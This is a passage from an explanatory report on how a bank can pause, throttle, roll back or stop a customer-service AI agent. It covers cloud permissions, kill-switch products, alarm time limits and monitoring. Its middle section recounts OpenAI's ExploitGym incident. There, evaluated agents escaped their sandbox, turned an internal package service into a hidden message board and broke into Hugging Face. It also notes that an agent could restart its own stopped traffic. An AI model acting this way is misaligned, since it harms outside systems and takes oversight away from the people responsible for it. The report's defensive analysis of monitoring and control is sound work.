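The last row matters most to the bank, whose most useful control is the refund switch. A hosting platform doesn't have this switch because the refund tool is part of the bank's own software. The bank can create one by running the tool as a separate program, which an engineer can stop without affecting the conversations. The bank can also send the agent's requests through a gateway, a program that checks each request before passing it on. MuleSoft's *Omni Gateway Agent Policies* describes a gateway that can restrict an agent by allowing or blocking particular tools,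 and throttle it by limiting how much text a model may process.

### Mild and drastic actions in one permission

Several of these permissions cover more than their names suggest. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for updating an endpoint, explains that a user sets the percentage of traffic each version of a model receives. The percentages must add up to 100 unless the list is empty. If it is empty, the endpoint accepts no traffic. An engineer can therefore use this setting to send everyone to an older version or to stop the service, but not to halve the total traffic. Google has a single permission for updating endpoints, so anyone who can move a tenth of the traffic to an older version can probably also cut off every customer.

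The same Google command can undo a colleague's stop. An update overwrites the current settings unless it carries a tag identifying the version the user last read. If a manager empties the list and an engineer then sends an update from a page opened five minutes earlier, the engineer could restart the traffic without knowing that anyone had stopped it.

In Kubernetes, anyone who can throttle a system by changing the number of running copies can also pause it by setting that number to zero. Permission to update the deployment is broader, because it also lets someone change which version the copies run, even to one nobody has approved.

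Amazon separates the actions more carefully. AWS's *UpdateEndpointWeightsAndCapacities* describes a command that changes how many servers run a version of a model and how much traffic each version gets. If the previous version is still running, someone with permission to use the command can move traffic back to it without permission to install anything new. But AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* warns that a single permission sometimes controls more than one operation.

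Ready-made roles often combine permissions that the platform separates. AWS's *SageMakerStudioProjectRoleMachineLearningPolicy*, one of Amazon's standard sets of permissions, lets its holder change an endpoint's traffic, replace its version and delete it. It also lets them delete the endpoint's saved configuration, which an engineer might need for a rollback. Google's administrator role includes every endpoint permission, and Google Cloud acknowledges that its predefined roles often contain more permissions than people need and recommends custom ones. An example "deployer" role published by Kubernetes (2017) lets its holder update and delete deployments.

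An administrator can't fix that Kubernetes role by adding a rule against deletion, because the rules can only add permissions. The bank would have to write a narrower role. AWS allows explicit denials, but they can leave gaps. It warns that a user who isn't allowed to view the description of a SageMaker resource can still find the same information through the search command.

These bundles recreate the problem of coarse controls. If the power to slow the agent comes with the power to delete it, the bank must either withhold both from the call-centre manager, who then can't respond to a minor problem, or grant both and risk one mistaken command ending the service. The bank can avoid this choice with a small control program that holds the broad permission and gives staff a few buttons for specific actions, such as "Halve the traffic" and "Return to an approved version". The program needs strong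 protection because anyone who takes it over gains that broad permission. The emergency stop should also work without this program.

The permissions on the agent's own account need the same care. Google's ready-made role for the service that runs agents on its platform includes permission to update and delete endpoints. If the bank's agent could act through an account with that role, it might be able to restart its own traffic after an engineer had stopped it. The agent needs permission to query the model, which Google offers separately, but no permission over the endpoint itself.

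### Products that stop agents at several levels

Some companies now sell narrow stop controls ready-made. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. MuleSoft says an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole tenant. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes a tenant as an entire company account. At the bank, these levels would mean halting one refund instruction, one conversation, the customer-service agent or every agent the bank runs.

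The operator can choose a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, or a hard stop, which ends the agent's traffic immediately. These resemble the controlled and immediate stops of factory machines. MuleSoft says the product also revokes the agent's credentials, so the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A restore command returns the agent to its state before the stop, and a log records who stopped what. Staff can order a stop from the control page or from chat programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams.

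MuleSoft's descriptions of its controls differ in places. Its account of its New York event lists three levels: pausing one session, freezing one type of agent and halting the whole fleet, with general release planned for the third quarter of 2026. The product manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, covers only quarantining a single agent, and only for customers who run the gateway themselves. A buyer who needs to stop a single session should ask for a demonstration.

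The manual also describes a narrower effect than the announcements do. Quarantine blocks the agent only from model connections where the customer has applied the kill-switch policy, so a connection without the policy would stay open. The bank's overnight refund program would also keep running.

According to the manual, quarantining an agent and restoring it require the same permissions, which include creating and editing gateway settings. A call-centre manager given these permissions to stop the agent could also restart it without anyone else's approval and change the gateway's settings. To separate these powers, the bank would need to put its own approval step in front of the product.

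Two products with the same name can also divide authority differently. MuleSoft argues that a person should decide whether to stop an agent, and its manual requires someone to review an agent's activity before quarantining it. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that warns an agent's owners and then automatically disables the agent if it keeps processing the same record in one day. The feature is mainly meant to prevent wasted charges, and it would not detect an agent that made a different bad refund to each customer.

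None of these products can stop an agent that the bank has forgotten about. MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 chief information security officers in which fewer than half could identify every AI agent running in their organisation. MuleSoft has an interest in that result because it sells software that finds agents. The bank still needs a complete list of its agents before it assigns roles.

### When the developer holds the control

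The bank can always pause its own use of the model it rents completely by no longer sending requests, and the developer can't prevent this. The bank usually has no finer control over the model. It can't repair the model, disable a capability inside it or bring back a version that the developer has withdrawn. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, said that ordinary deployers lack the technical means to build such functions into a supplier's system. She also said that some companies were already asking suppliers for kill-switch terms in their contracts, and that large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature.

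Duffus and May recommend that banks ask suppliers for prompt notice of incidents, notice of changes to the model, information about the model and its data, and warnings about complaints that point to a fault. They note that older software contracts typically don't give the customer authority to take a supplier's system offline. Wolters Kluwer, which employs Duffus and May, surveyed 230 US banking professionals, and about 72% named either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. US regulators won't resolve these questions for banks soon, because their April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

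Most of the terms that Duffus and May list give the bank information. The bank also needs terms that give it something to do with that information:

| Problem | What the bank can do alone | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version gives wrong advice | Stop using the model | The right to stay on the previous version for a fixed period |
| An AI feature inside purchased software misbehaves | Turn off the whole product | A switch for that feature, which the bank's own staff can use |
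| The developer discovers a flaw | Nothing, until it learns of the flaw | Notice within a set number of hours, by telephone at night |
| The developer suspends the model | Move to its fallback service | A warning, where the law allows one, and help with moving to another model |

A switch that the bank can use itself protects it better than a supplier's promise to act. If only the supplier had a refund switch and took four hours to respond, the bank would lose about $667,000 at the agent's worst rate. A contract promising a response within four hours would not reduce that loss.

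Contracts also can't give the bank power over a developer that is obeying a government order. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a customer with a right to 30 days' notice might have had a claim for compensation, but would still have lost access to the models. The bank needs a fallback from a different supplier for such cases.

### Break-glass access

No set of roles anticipates every emergency. The on-call engineer may be ill, or a rollback may be urgent when the only person on duty is the risk officer. Break-glass access is an emergency permission that lets people go beyond their normal role and leaves a record for later review. The name comes from breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm, according to *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*. Hospitals use it to let a doctor open the records of an unconscious patient who isn't assigned to them in the system.

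*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, explains that hospitals can't rely on better rules alone, because care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules. In a crisis, having the information also matters more than privacy. But allowing emergency access lets everyone trained for emergencies open confidential records, even without a medical reason.

Opening a medical record exposes it permanently, but the bank can reverse a pause of the AI system. The bank can therefore let break-glass access cover stronger stops and returns to approved versions, but not restarts, deletions or new instructions for the agent. The access should expire after an hour, and using it should immediately alert the other people responsible for the agent. The person who used it can explain why later. The ordinary emergency stop should never require break-glass access.

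### A hospital where the exception became routine

Break-glass access works only while people use it rarely. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied access logs from a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records. The system used role-based access control, with exceptions for cases that the roles did not cover. They found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

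The most likely explanation is that the roles did not fit the work. A nurse whose role doesn't cover half the patients on the ward will override the system many times a day and soon stop treating an override as unusual. The 2009 thesis drew a similar conclusion from logs, interviews, workshops and observation, and recommended fitting access control to how care is actually given.

Frequent overrides also make review impractical. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian report, simulated two scenarios in a fictional hospital system and concluded that a large hospital could not check every override, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job. It also estimated that a different design would save staff considerable time, because they would no longer have to unblock information they needed for everyday work.

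The hospital study gives only indirect support to the idea that badly fitting permissions lead to lax practice. It concerns reading records, which staff do all day, whereas people rarely stop an AI system. It's also impossible to tell from logs whether an override was justified, so patients may have received better care because staff ignored the intended limits. The comparison is closest for controls that the bank's staff use every day, such as blocking a single refund.

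Suppose the bank takes half an hour to review each use of break-glass access. If employees use it twice a month, the reviews take an hour a month. But if engineers need it ten times a day because their role doesn't include the refund switch, the reviews take 150 hours a month, nearly a full-time job. The bank would soon stop doing them, and a real abuse would look like every other entry in the log. The bank should treat frequent use as evidence that a role lacks a permission, and add that permission to the role.

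### Changes to Grok's instructions

The bank can also grant access to a powerful control too freely. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change, which co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made without asking for approval.

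A similar incident followed in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and acknowledged that whoever made it had bypassed review. It promised to add further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish the prompts, and to keep a monitoring team on duty at all hours.

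In May, the company required review of prompt changes, but someone was still able to change the prompt without it. A prompt change takes seconds and, like a full shutdown, affects every user, but it attracts less attention because the service keeps running.

The bank should require two people to approve any new instructions for its agent, and the software should reject instructions that lack both approvals. One engineer should be able to restore instructions that two people have already approved, because this introduces nothing new and waiting for a second person would delay the removal of a bad change.

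### What more roles cost

Fine-grained permissions take a lot of work to write. Five roles and five controls require 25 decisions for one agent. If the bank runs 40 agents with different tools, it has 1,000 decisions to make, and to revise whenever an agent or a job changes. Evered and Bogeholz (2004), in *A Case Study in Access Control Requirements for a Health Information System*, tried to give each person only the access they needed in a small, real health information system. Even there, the rules became very complex, and the usual access lists could not express them easily or clearly.

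If 1% of the bank's 1,000 decisions are wrong, it has ten mistakes to find, some harder to notice than others. An employee who can't open a customer's account will complain the same morning, but a manager who lacks permission to pause the agent may not find out until they need to do it. People with too many permissions are unlikely to report it. Small errors in the settings can also prevent the bank from stopping an agent. MuleSoft's product compares agents' names character by character, so one mistyped letter in its list of blocked agents would leave the intended agent running.

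Giving more people the power to stop the agent also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose 24 employees can pause the agent and each account has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that an attacker steals at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁴, or about 11%, compared with 1.5% if only three people have the permission. If staff can also stop the agent from a chat program, an attacker may be able to stop it with just a stolen chat account.

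The harm from a stolen account depends on what the account can do. An hour's pause costs the bank about $8,300, so if each theft led to one false pause, the expected loss from all 24 accounts would be about $1,000 a year. That is little to pay for having someone available at any hour. If the same accounts could delete the agent and its records, a single theft might cost millions. The bank should therefore let many people pause the agent but very few delete it. It also has to count a second pause within a few hours as an extension, which needs two people. Otherwise a thief could keep the agent offline by pausing it again every hour.

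The bank can reduce the work by using the same few roles for most agents and writing special ones only for agents that can do serious harm. An agent that suggests meeting times needs only an off switch that anyone on the team may use.

### Permissions for the bank's agent

The customer-service agent can move money, which justifies a full set of roles. Each entry gives the broadest scope the role can affect, and whoever holds the role can act alone unless the entry names someone else.

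| Role | Throttle | Restrict | Pause | Roll back | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre employee | No | Refunds in a conversation they are handling | That conversation | No | That conversation |
| Call-centre manager | Whole agent | Refunds for all customers | Whole agent for an hour; longer with the engineer or risk officer | No | Any one conversation |
| On-call engineer | Whole agent | Refunds for all customers | Whole agent for an hour; longer with the manager or risk officer | Whole agent, to an approved version; with the product owner if that version has known faults | Any one conversation |
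| Risk officer | Whole agent | Refunds for all customers | Whole agent for an hour; longer with the manager or engineer | No | Whole agent, with an executive |
| Executive | No | No | No | No | Whole agent, with the risk officer |

Customers need no role, because the button in their chat window affects only their own conversation. The engineer can end a single conversation as well as pause all of them, so stopping one runaway conversation at night doesn't require interrupting about 70 customers. Executives need no role either. Their accounts are frequently targeted, and an executive who wants a pause can telephone any of the three people who hold that control, which takes a minute.

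Nobody's everyday account should have permission to delete the agent's records or the only copy of its settings. A separate program should hold that permission and act only after the three approvals that deletion already requires and a delay of several days, during which any approver can cancel. Administrators who assign the roles may also be able to give themselves any of the controls in the table. On Google's platform, for example, the administrator role includes the power to change who has access to an endpoint. The bank should require a second administrator to approve any change to these roles, and should notify the risk officer of each change.

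## Setting alarms, time limits and what happens when nobody answers

An engineer with permission to pause the agent can't do so while asleep or unaware that anything is wrong. The bank also needs to decide who hears each alarm, how long they have to respond and whether the agent keeps running if they don't. OpenAI had security monitoring and on-call staff when its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but staff didn't stop the evaluation until more than three weeks after the first alert they traced to it.

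### From the first alert to the stop

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in an isolated environment but could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. They turned this service into a message board and a route to other systems. The main events come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

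| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep (a search for ways into other machines), which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
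| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover | They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | No new alarm | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Nothing, although agents had reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
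| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | They blocked the evaluation from running at all |

The agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within a day of the restart. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect any of this activity until 19 July.

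The tool that raised the alarm on 27 June had detected real activity, and the people who responded correctly traced it to the evaluation and its improvised message board. They decided the activity was tolerable, and their findings did not reach the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later. A rule that stopped the evaluation when nobody answered would have made no difference that day, because people did answer the alarm.

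On 5 July the responders treated the problem mainly as a fault in Artifactory. They removed a shared credential, blocked the weak points they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Two days later OpenAI restarted the evaluations without understanding why the agents were attacking the service, and the agents found another way through.

### Whether a narrower control would have helped

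Coarse controls might explain part of the delay. After the incident, OpenAI began building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, so that responders could stop them quickly and completely. Its existing controls were evidently not good enough for that. OpenAI had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down by 23 July, but staff later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

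But the technical report does not show that the on-call staff lacked a narrower option on 27 June. They were considering whether to stop one evaluation run, which was already fairly narrow. In July, OpenAI took a single service offline and later disabled a single evaluation, so it had some controls between doing nothing and stopping all research.

Missing information better explains the decisions in early July. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task, but they did not run on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

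The first alert may also have looked normal because ExploitGym gives agents software to attack, so a port sweep could have looked like part of an agent's task. This is only a guess, since OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons, but the bank could easily make the same mistake. If its security team spends a week trying to trick the agent into paying false refunds, staff may dismiss a real attack as part of the test. The bank should decide beforehand which accounts and systems the test may affect, and treat activity anywhere else as real.

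Authority may also have been unclear. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff "advised" against a stop but does not say who had the authority to order one. It has since promised to specify who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It also acknowledges that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the incident.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

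OpenAI's main change was a default-to-stop rule, under which activity halts unless a responsible person shows within a set time that the alarm is false. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. The system then pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

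On 27 June, responders could let the evaluation continue because they did not think the activity was serious enough to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but the port sweep it reported had happened.

They might still have called it a false alarm, arguing that an agent in a hacking test was behaving as expected. To prevent this, the bank should count an alert as a false alarm only if the event did not happen or someone had authorised it in advance, even if the event seems harmless. The rule also depends on the monitor giving the alert a high enough severity, which it might not have done for a port sweep inside a test environment.

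If each step takes as long as OpenAI allows, about an hour passes between the monitor's finding and the pause. OpenAI's Control Room, the central system for stopping research jobs, adds at most 35 seconds. The agents can act faster than that. On 11 July they uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 4:35 am UTC, and by 5:04 they had posted stolen credentials on their message board. But they took several more hours to gain control of whole clusters of machines, so stopping them an hour after the upload would still have prevented much of the damage.

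The word "expected" means the pause still depends on a person. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that will end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. For severe problems, the company eventually wants shutdowns that need no human decision. Training work already stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

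That case suits an automatic stop. OpenAI trains these models in an environment with no internet connection, so any contact with the internet means something is wrong, even if the cause is a misplaced cable rather than a misbehaving model. Ending an evaluation automatically also does fairly little harm, because staff can run it again. The bank can't rerun a conversation with a customer whose card has just stopped working, so if its staff don't answer, the result should be a pause that they can lift.

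A monitor can't raise an alarm if it has crashed or, like OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors in July, was never running on the system in question. Control Room stops model output if Control Room itself goes down. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by reward and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The bank can detect when its monitor isn't running by having it send a signal every minute and treating a missing signal as an alarm.

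### Ten seconds on a train

Trains have a much shorter time limit. CEN's *Railway applications* (2022), a European standard for mainline trains, covers how a passenger's alarm reaches the driver and how the driver can respond. According to BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system*, the driver can keep the train moving or stop it at a safe place. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform or if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm.

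The European Union's technical rules for passenger trains, Regulation 1302/2014, give the driver ten seconds, plus or minus one, to acknowledge the alarm. If the driver doesn't, the train starts to brake, though the driver can override the braking at any time. If the train is standing at a platform or just leaving one, it brakes immediately, and the driver can release the brakes only after it has stopped.

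The difference makes sense because stopping at a platform is usually safe and help is close by, while stopping between stations may put passengers in more danger. By the same reasoning, the bank can pause one conversation immediately because doing so causes little harm. Pausing the whole agent may strand customers who need help, so the bank should usually give someone a short time to respond first.

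A driver's acknowledgement of the alarm shows that someone is awake, knows about the problem and has taken charge of it, but not that the alarm is false. OpenAI's responders have to do more than acknowledge an alarm. This stricter rule is reasonable because an agent attacking other computers becomes more dangerous the longer it runs, whereas a train that keeps moving will usually reach a safer place within minutes.

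The bank could use both ideas by giving the engineer five minutes to acknowledge an alarm and another 15 to decide what to do. If nobody acknowledges it, the stop comes after five minutes. If the engineer acknowledges it and then goes back to sleep, the stop comes after 20. At the agent's worst rate of loss, those delays would cost about $14,000 and $56,000. The bank should not rely on either time limit to deal with a flaw that loses money this quickly.

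### Knight Capital and the limit that stopped nothing

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, described the events in an order published in October 2013. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges. Old code on that server kept sending orders after the customers' trades were complete. Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

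In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error connected to the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. No particular person had to respond, and the lack of a response triggered no further action.

Once trading began, Knight's technical staff searched for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate procedures to guide staff in such an incident. Cutting the faulty system off from the exchanges first would have given the staff time to find the cause.

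Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The company ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars. The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. The broker must control these limits directly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for violating it.

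Knight lacked automatic limits, useful alarms and a plan for stopping trading before it understood the fault. These gaps seem to have mattered more than the coarseness of its controls. Its losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so giving staff 30 minutes to investigate would have allowed about $300 million of losses. Even the ten seconds a train driver gets would have cost about $1.7 million.

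A time limit for people therefore has to fit the speed of the harm, and some harms are too fast for any human response. The bank's version of the market-access rule would be a cap in the payment system that the agent can't change. Suppose legitimate refunds come to about $3,000 an hour and the bank blocks refunds once the hourly total passes $10,000. At the agent's worst rate, the cap would take effect in less than four minutes. If the agent wrongly paid $200 in only one conversation out of a hundred, it would add about $1,700 an hour and the total would stay below the cap. The bank needs a monitor to find slower flaws like this.

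### A hundred false alarms a day

The bank's monitor reads each of the agent's 20,000 daily conversations and looks for serious trouble, such as the agent revealing another customer's account. On an ordinary day, two conversations contain real cases. The monitor catches 90% of real cases, an average of 1.8 a day, and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless conversations, about 100 a day, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

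In general, if *r* is the share of conversations with a real problem, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Because *r* is only 0.01%, most of the alarms come from harmless conversations. A monitor that caught every real case would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.8% to 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%, less than a fiftieth of what it is now.

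If every alarm paused the whole agent for 30 minutes while someone checked, the agent would run for about 14 minutes between pauses, since it has no conversations to set off new alarms while paused. Customers could use it for about a third of the day. At $200,000 for a lost day of service, the bank would lose about $136,000 a day to find fewer than two problems.

Pausing only the suspicious conversation would interrupt about 102 customers a day, or one in every 200. If an employee needs five minutes to read each conversation, the work takes eight and a half hours, spread over several shifts. Losing a conversation completely costs the bank $10 on average, so even if all 102 customers gave up, the bank would lose only about $1,000 in service.

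The bank can afford that, but not every kind of error is worth that much to prevent. The monitor catches 1.8 real cases a day, so the interruptions are justified only if each case would otherwise cost the bank more than about $570, plus staff time. A mistaken refund costs at most $200, so the bank should use the monitor for leaks of customers' data and similar harms, and check ordinary refunds after they have gone through.

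LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* describes an earlier OpenAI system that examined sessions of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes after they ended. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts that people had to review. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, and others they had not. An alarm can therefore help human reviewers even if it is wrong too often to justify stopping a whole system.

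### Checking an alarm before anyone acts on it

The bank can improve its alarms by checking them in stages. Suppose a slower and more expensive model reads each flagged conversation and passes on 95% of the real cases but only 5% of the false alarms, and a third check, of payment records, passes on the same percentages of what remains.

| After | Real cases found per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Time lost per day if each alarm paused the whole agent for 30 minutes |
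|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first monitor | 1.8 | 100 | 2% | 51 hours |
| The second check | 1.7 | 5 | 25% | 3.4 hours |
| The third check | 1.6 | 0.25 | 87% | 56 minutes |

After three stages, most alarms are real, but the bank misses 19% of real cases instead of 10%. The stages are likely to make some of the same errors, as voting sensors do, so the actual improvement would probably be smaller.

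OpenAI uses a similar structure. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before the human response: detectors that examine a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. The first layer checks every token, or small piece of text, that the model produces, and only suspicious cases go on to the later layers, which need more computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring still adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

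Each stage takes time, so the bank should pause a suspicious conversation after the first alarm and run the later checks during the pause. A slow check then delays one customer but doesn't give the agent more time to do harm.

A problem in one conversation, even a certain one, does not show that the whole agent is faulty. A sudden rise in alarms is better evidence. With 100 false alarms spread evenly over the day, the bank expects about four an hour, and twelve or more in the same hour would happen by chance only about once a month. A new flaw that affected one conversation in a hundred would add seven or eight alarms an hour, and the total would reach twelve in about half of all hours. If the flaw affected every conversation, the total would reach twelve in about a minute.

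The bank would need to adjust the limit for busy periods. If half the day's conversations came in four hours, the bank would expect about 12 false alarms in each of those hours, enough to trigger the rule most afternoons. The bank could instead compare the number of alarms with the number of conversations.

### Pausing first or investigating first

When an alarm might affect the whole agent, the bank has to decide whether to leave it running while someone investigates. Let *L* be the loss per minute if the alarm is real, and *S* the cost per minute of a pause. If the chance that the alarm is real is *p*, each minute of waiting costs *pL* on average, while each minute of pausing costs *S*. Pausing first is better when

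*p* > *S*/*L*.

Pausing the whole agent costs the bank about $139 a minute, and a flaw that affects every conversation costs about $2,780 a minute. The bank should therefore pause the agent before investigating if the chance of such a flaw is above 5%. At a 25% chance, letting the agent run during a 30-minute investigation would cost about $20,800 on average, while pausing it would cost about $4,200.

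If the flaw affected only one conversation in a hundred, it would cost about $28 a minute, less than pausing the agent would. The bank should then keep the agent running while it investigates, even if it is sure the flaw exists, and use a narrower control such as disabling refunds.

The calculation assumes that the bank can undo the harm by paying money. The bank can't take back a customer's private data once the agent has sent it to a stranger, so a much smaller chance of such a leak should be enough to justify pausing the agent first.

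If an unanswered alarm stops the agent, the number of needless stops depends heavily on how often alarms are false. Suppose the bank can reach each on-call person 80% of the time. If it called one person about each of the 100 daily false alarms, about 20 calls would go unanswered, and a healthy agent would be stopped 20 times a day. If it called one person only after twelve alarms in an hour, false alarms would stop the agent about once every five months. Calling three people in turn would reduce that to about once in 11 years, unless something such as a telephone failure made all three unreachable.

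A default-to-stop rule for the whole agent is therefore practical only for rare, well-tested alarms. For the bank's agent, the following rules would work:

| Alarm | What happens automatically | Who hears about it | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation looks suspicious | That conversation pauses | Call-centre staff | It stays paused, and the customer receives a telephone number |
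| Suspicious conversations reach twelve in an hour | Each one pauses, and the agent otherwise keeps running | On-call engineer, then the manager, then the risk officer, five minutes apart | Refunds switch off after 15 minutes |
| The monitor stops sending its signal | The agent keeps running | The same three people, in the same order | Refunds switch off after 15 minutes |
| Refunds pass $10,000 in an hour | Refunds switch off | All three at once | Refunds stay off |
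| The agent gets into a system it has no permission to use | The whole agent pauses and loses its credentials | All three at once | The agent stays paused |

Fifteen minutes is acceptable for a rise in suspicious conversations because a flaw affecting one conversation in a hundred costs about $420 in that time, and the refund cap limits the damage from a flaw that loses money faster. Calling people five minutes apart makes clear whose turn it is to respond. Whoever answers then has 15 minutes to decide, and refunds switch off if they don't.

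If an agent is paused because nobody answered an alarm, the pause should not expire after an hour, as a pause ordered by one person normally does. Otherwise the agent would restart if nobody looked at the problem within that hour.

Automatic stops also give outsiders a way to interfere. If twelve suspicious conversations can switch off refunds, someone could open twelve chats and type whatever sets off the monitor. The bank can make this harder by counting each verified customer only once, but a determined group could still trigger the stop. They could only delay other customers' refunds until an employee checks the conversations. If the same alarm withdrew the whole agent, twelve people could cut off 20,000 conversations a day.

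## Getting people to use the authority they have

Even if an alarm wakes the bank's engineer, the engineer may decide to leave the agent running. Workers in dangerous industries often have stop-work authority, a recognised right to halt a job they think is unsafe, but they often don't use it. This is partly because they fear blame, and partly because stopping may leave them with no acceptable way to get the work done.

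### A refinery that kept running

On 6 August 2012 a pipe began leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Workers removed insulation from the pipe while the unit that distils crude oil kept running. The pipe later ruptured and caused a large fire.

Chevron's policy gave everyone the authority to stop unsafe work. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), some workers were uneasy and recommended shutting the unit down, but none formally used that authority. One employee said they should shut down if they couldn't isolate the pipe, then walked away and left the decision to the head operator. Another suggested stopping to rethink the job, and a manager replied that the job was an emergency and had to be done immediately. That employee gave up because, as they put it, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job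 myself."

Workers at the same refinery had stopped smaller jobs, for example when a colleague skipped a step or wore the wrong protective equipment. Shutting down the crude unit is far more disruptive than stopping one person's task, because it stops a large part of the refinery. The workers could not isolate the leaking pipe, which would have been a much milder option. The lack of a milder option may have contributed to their silence, but so may the presence of managers and the apparent agreement of everyone else.

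The problem extends beyond this refinery. The Board cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, which found that they directly intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted that they could stop the unsafe work.

The Board concluded that companies should not rely on stop-work authority in emergencies, because it requires individuals to assert themselves when the pressure to finish is greatest. It recommended setting shutdown criteria in advance, so that workers only have to check whether a leak meets them. Chevron has since adopted a procedure for responding to leaks. The bank's posted thresholds serve the same purpose, though "twelve suspicious conversations in an hour" is easier to check than "a 57% chance of a real flaw".

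### What gas workers said and what water crews did

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that whether workers stop unsafe work depends on the circumstances as well as on each worker's willingness. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, list some of the obstacles these workers described, including fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk, and doubts about their own credibility. Experience and job security also mattered. Support from managers and colleagues made stopping easier, as did a written policy that workers could cite as their reason.

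Havinga and colleagues then watched people at work instead. Havinga spent three months at a water utility and went out with six repair crews, ten operators in all. Some crews had one operator with a truck, and others had two operators with an excavator. The researchers counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered or decided against finishing a job at the assigned time with its usual people.

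Crews often stopped jobs. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half the jobs Havinga saw, and at least one job was stopped on more than half of the days. A job might be easier with different tools or a bigger crew, or might take longer than the rest of the shift. Crews usually returned it to the dispatchers and explained what the next crew would need. Dispatchers expected this and did not ask crews to justify themselves. Operators saw it as part of doing the job well, not as a safety decision.

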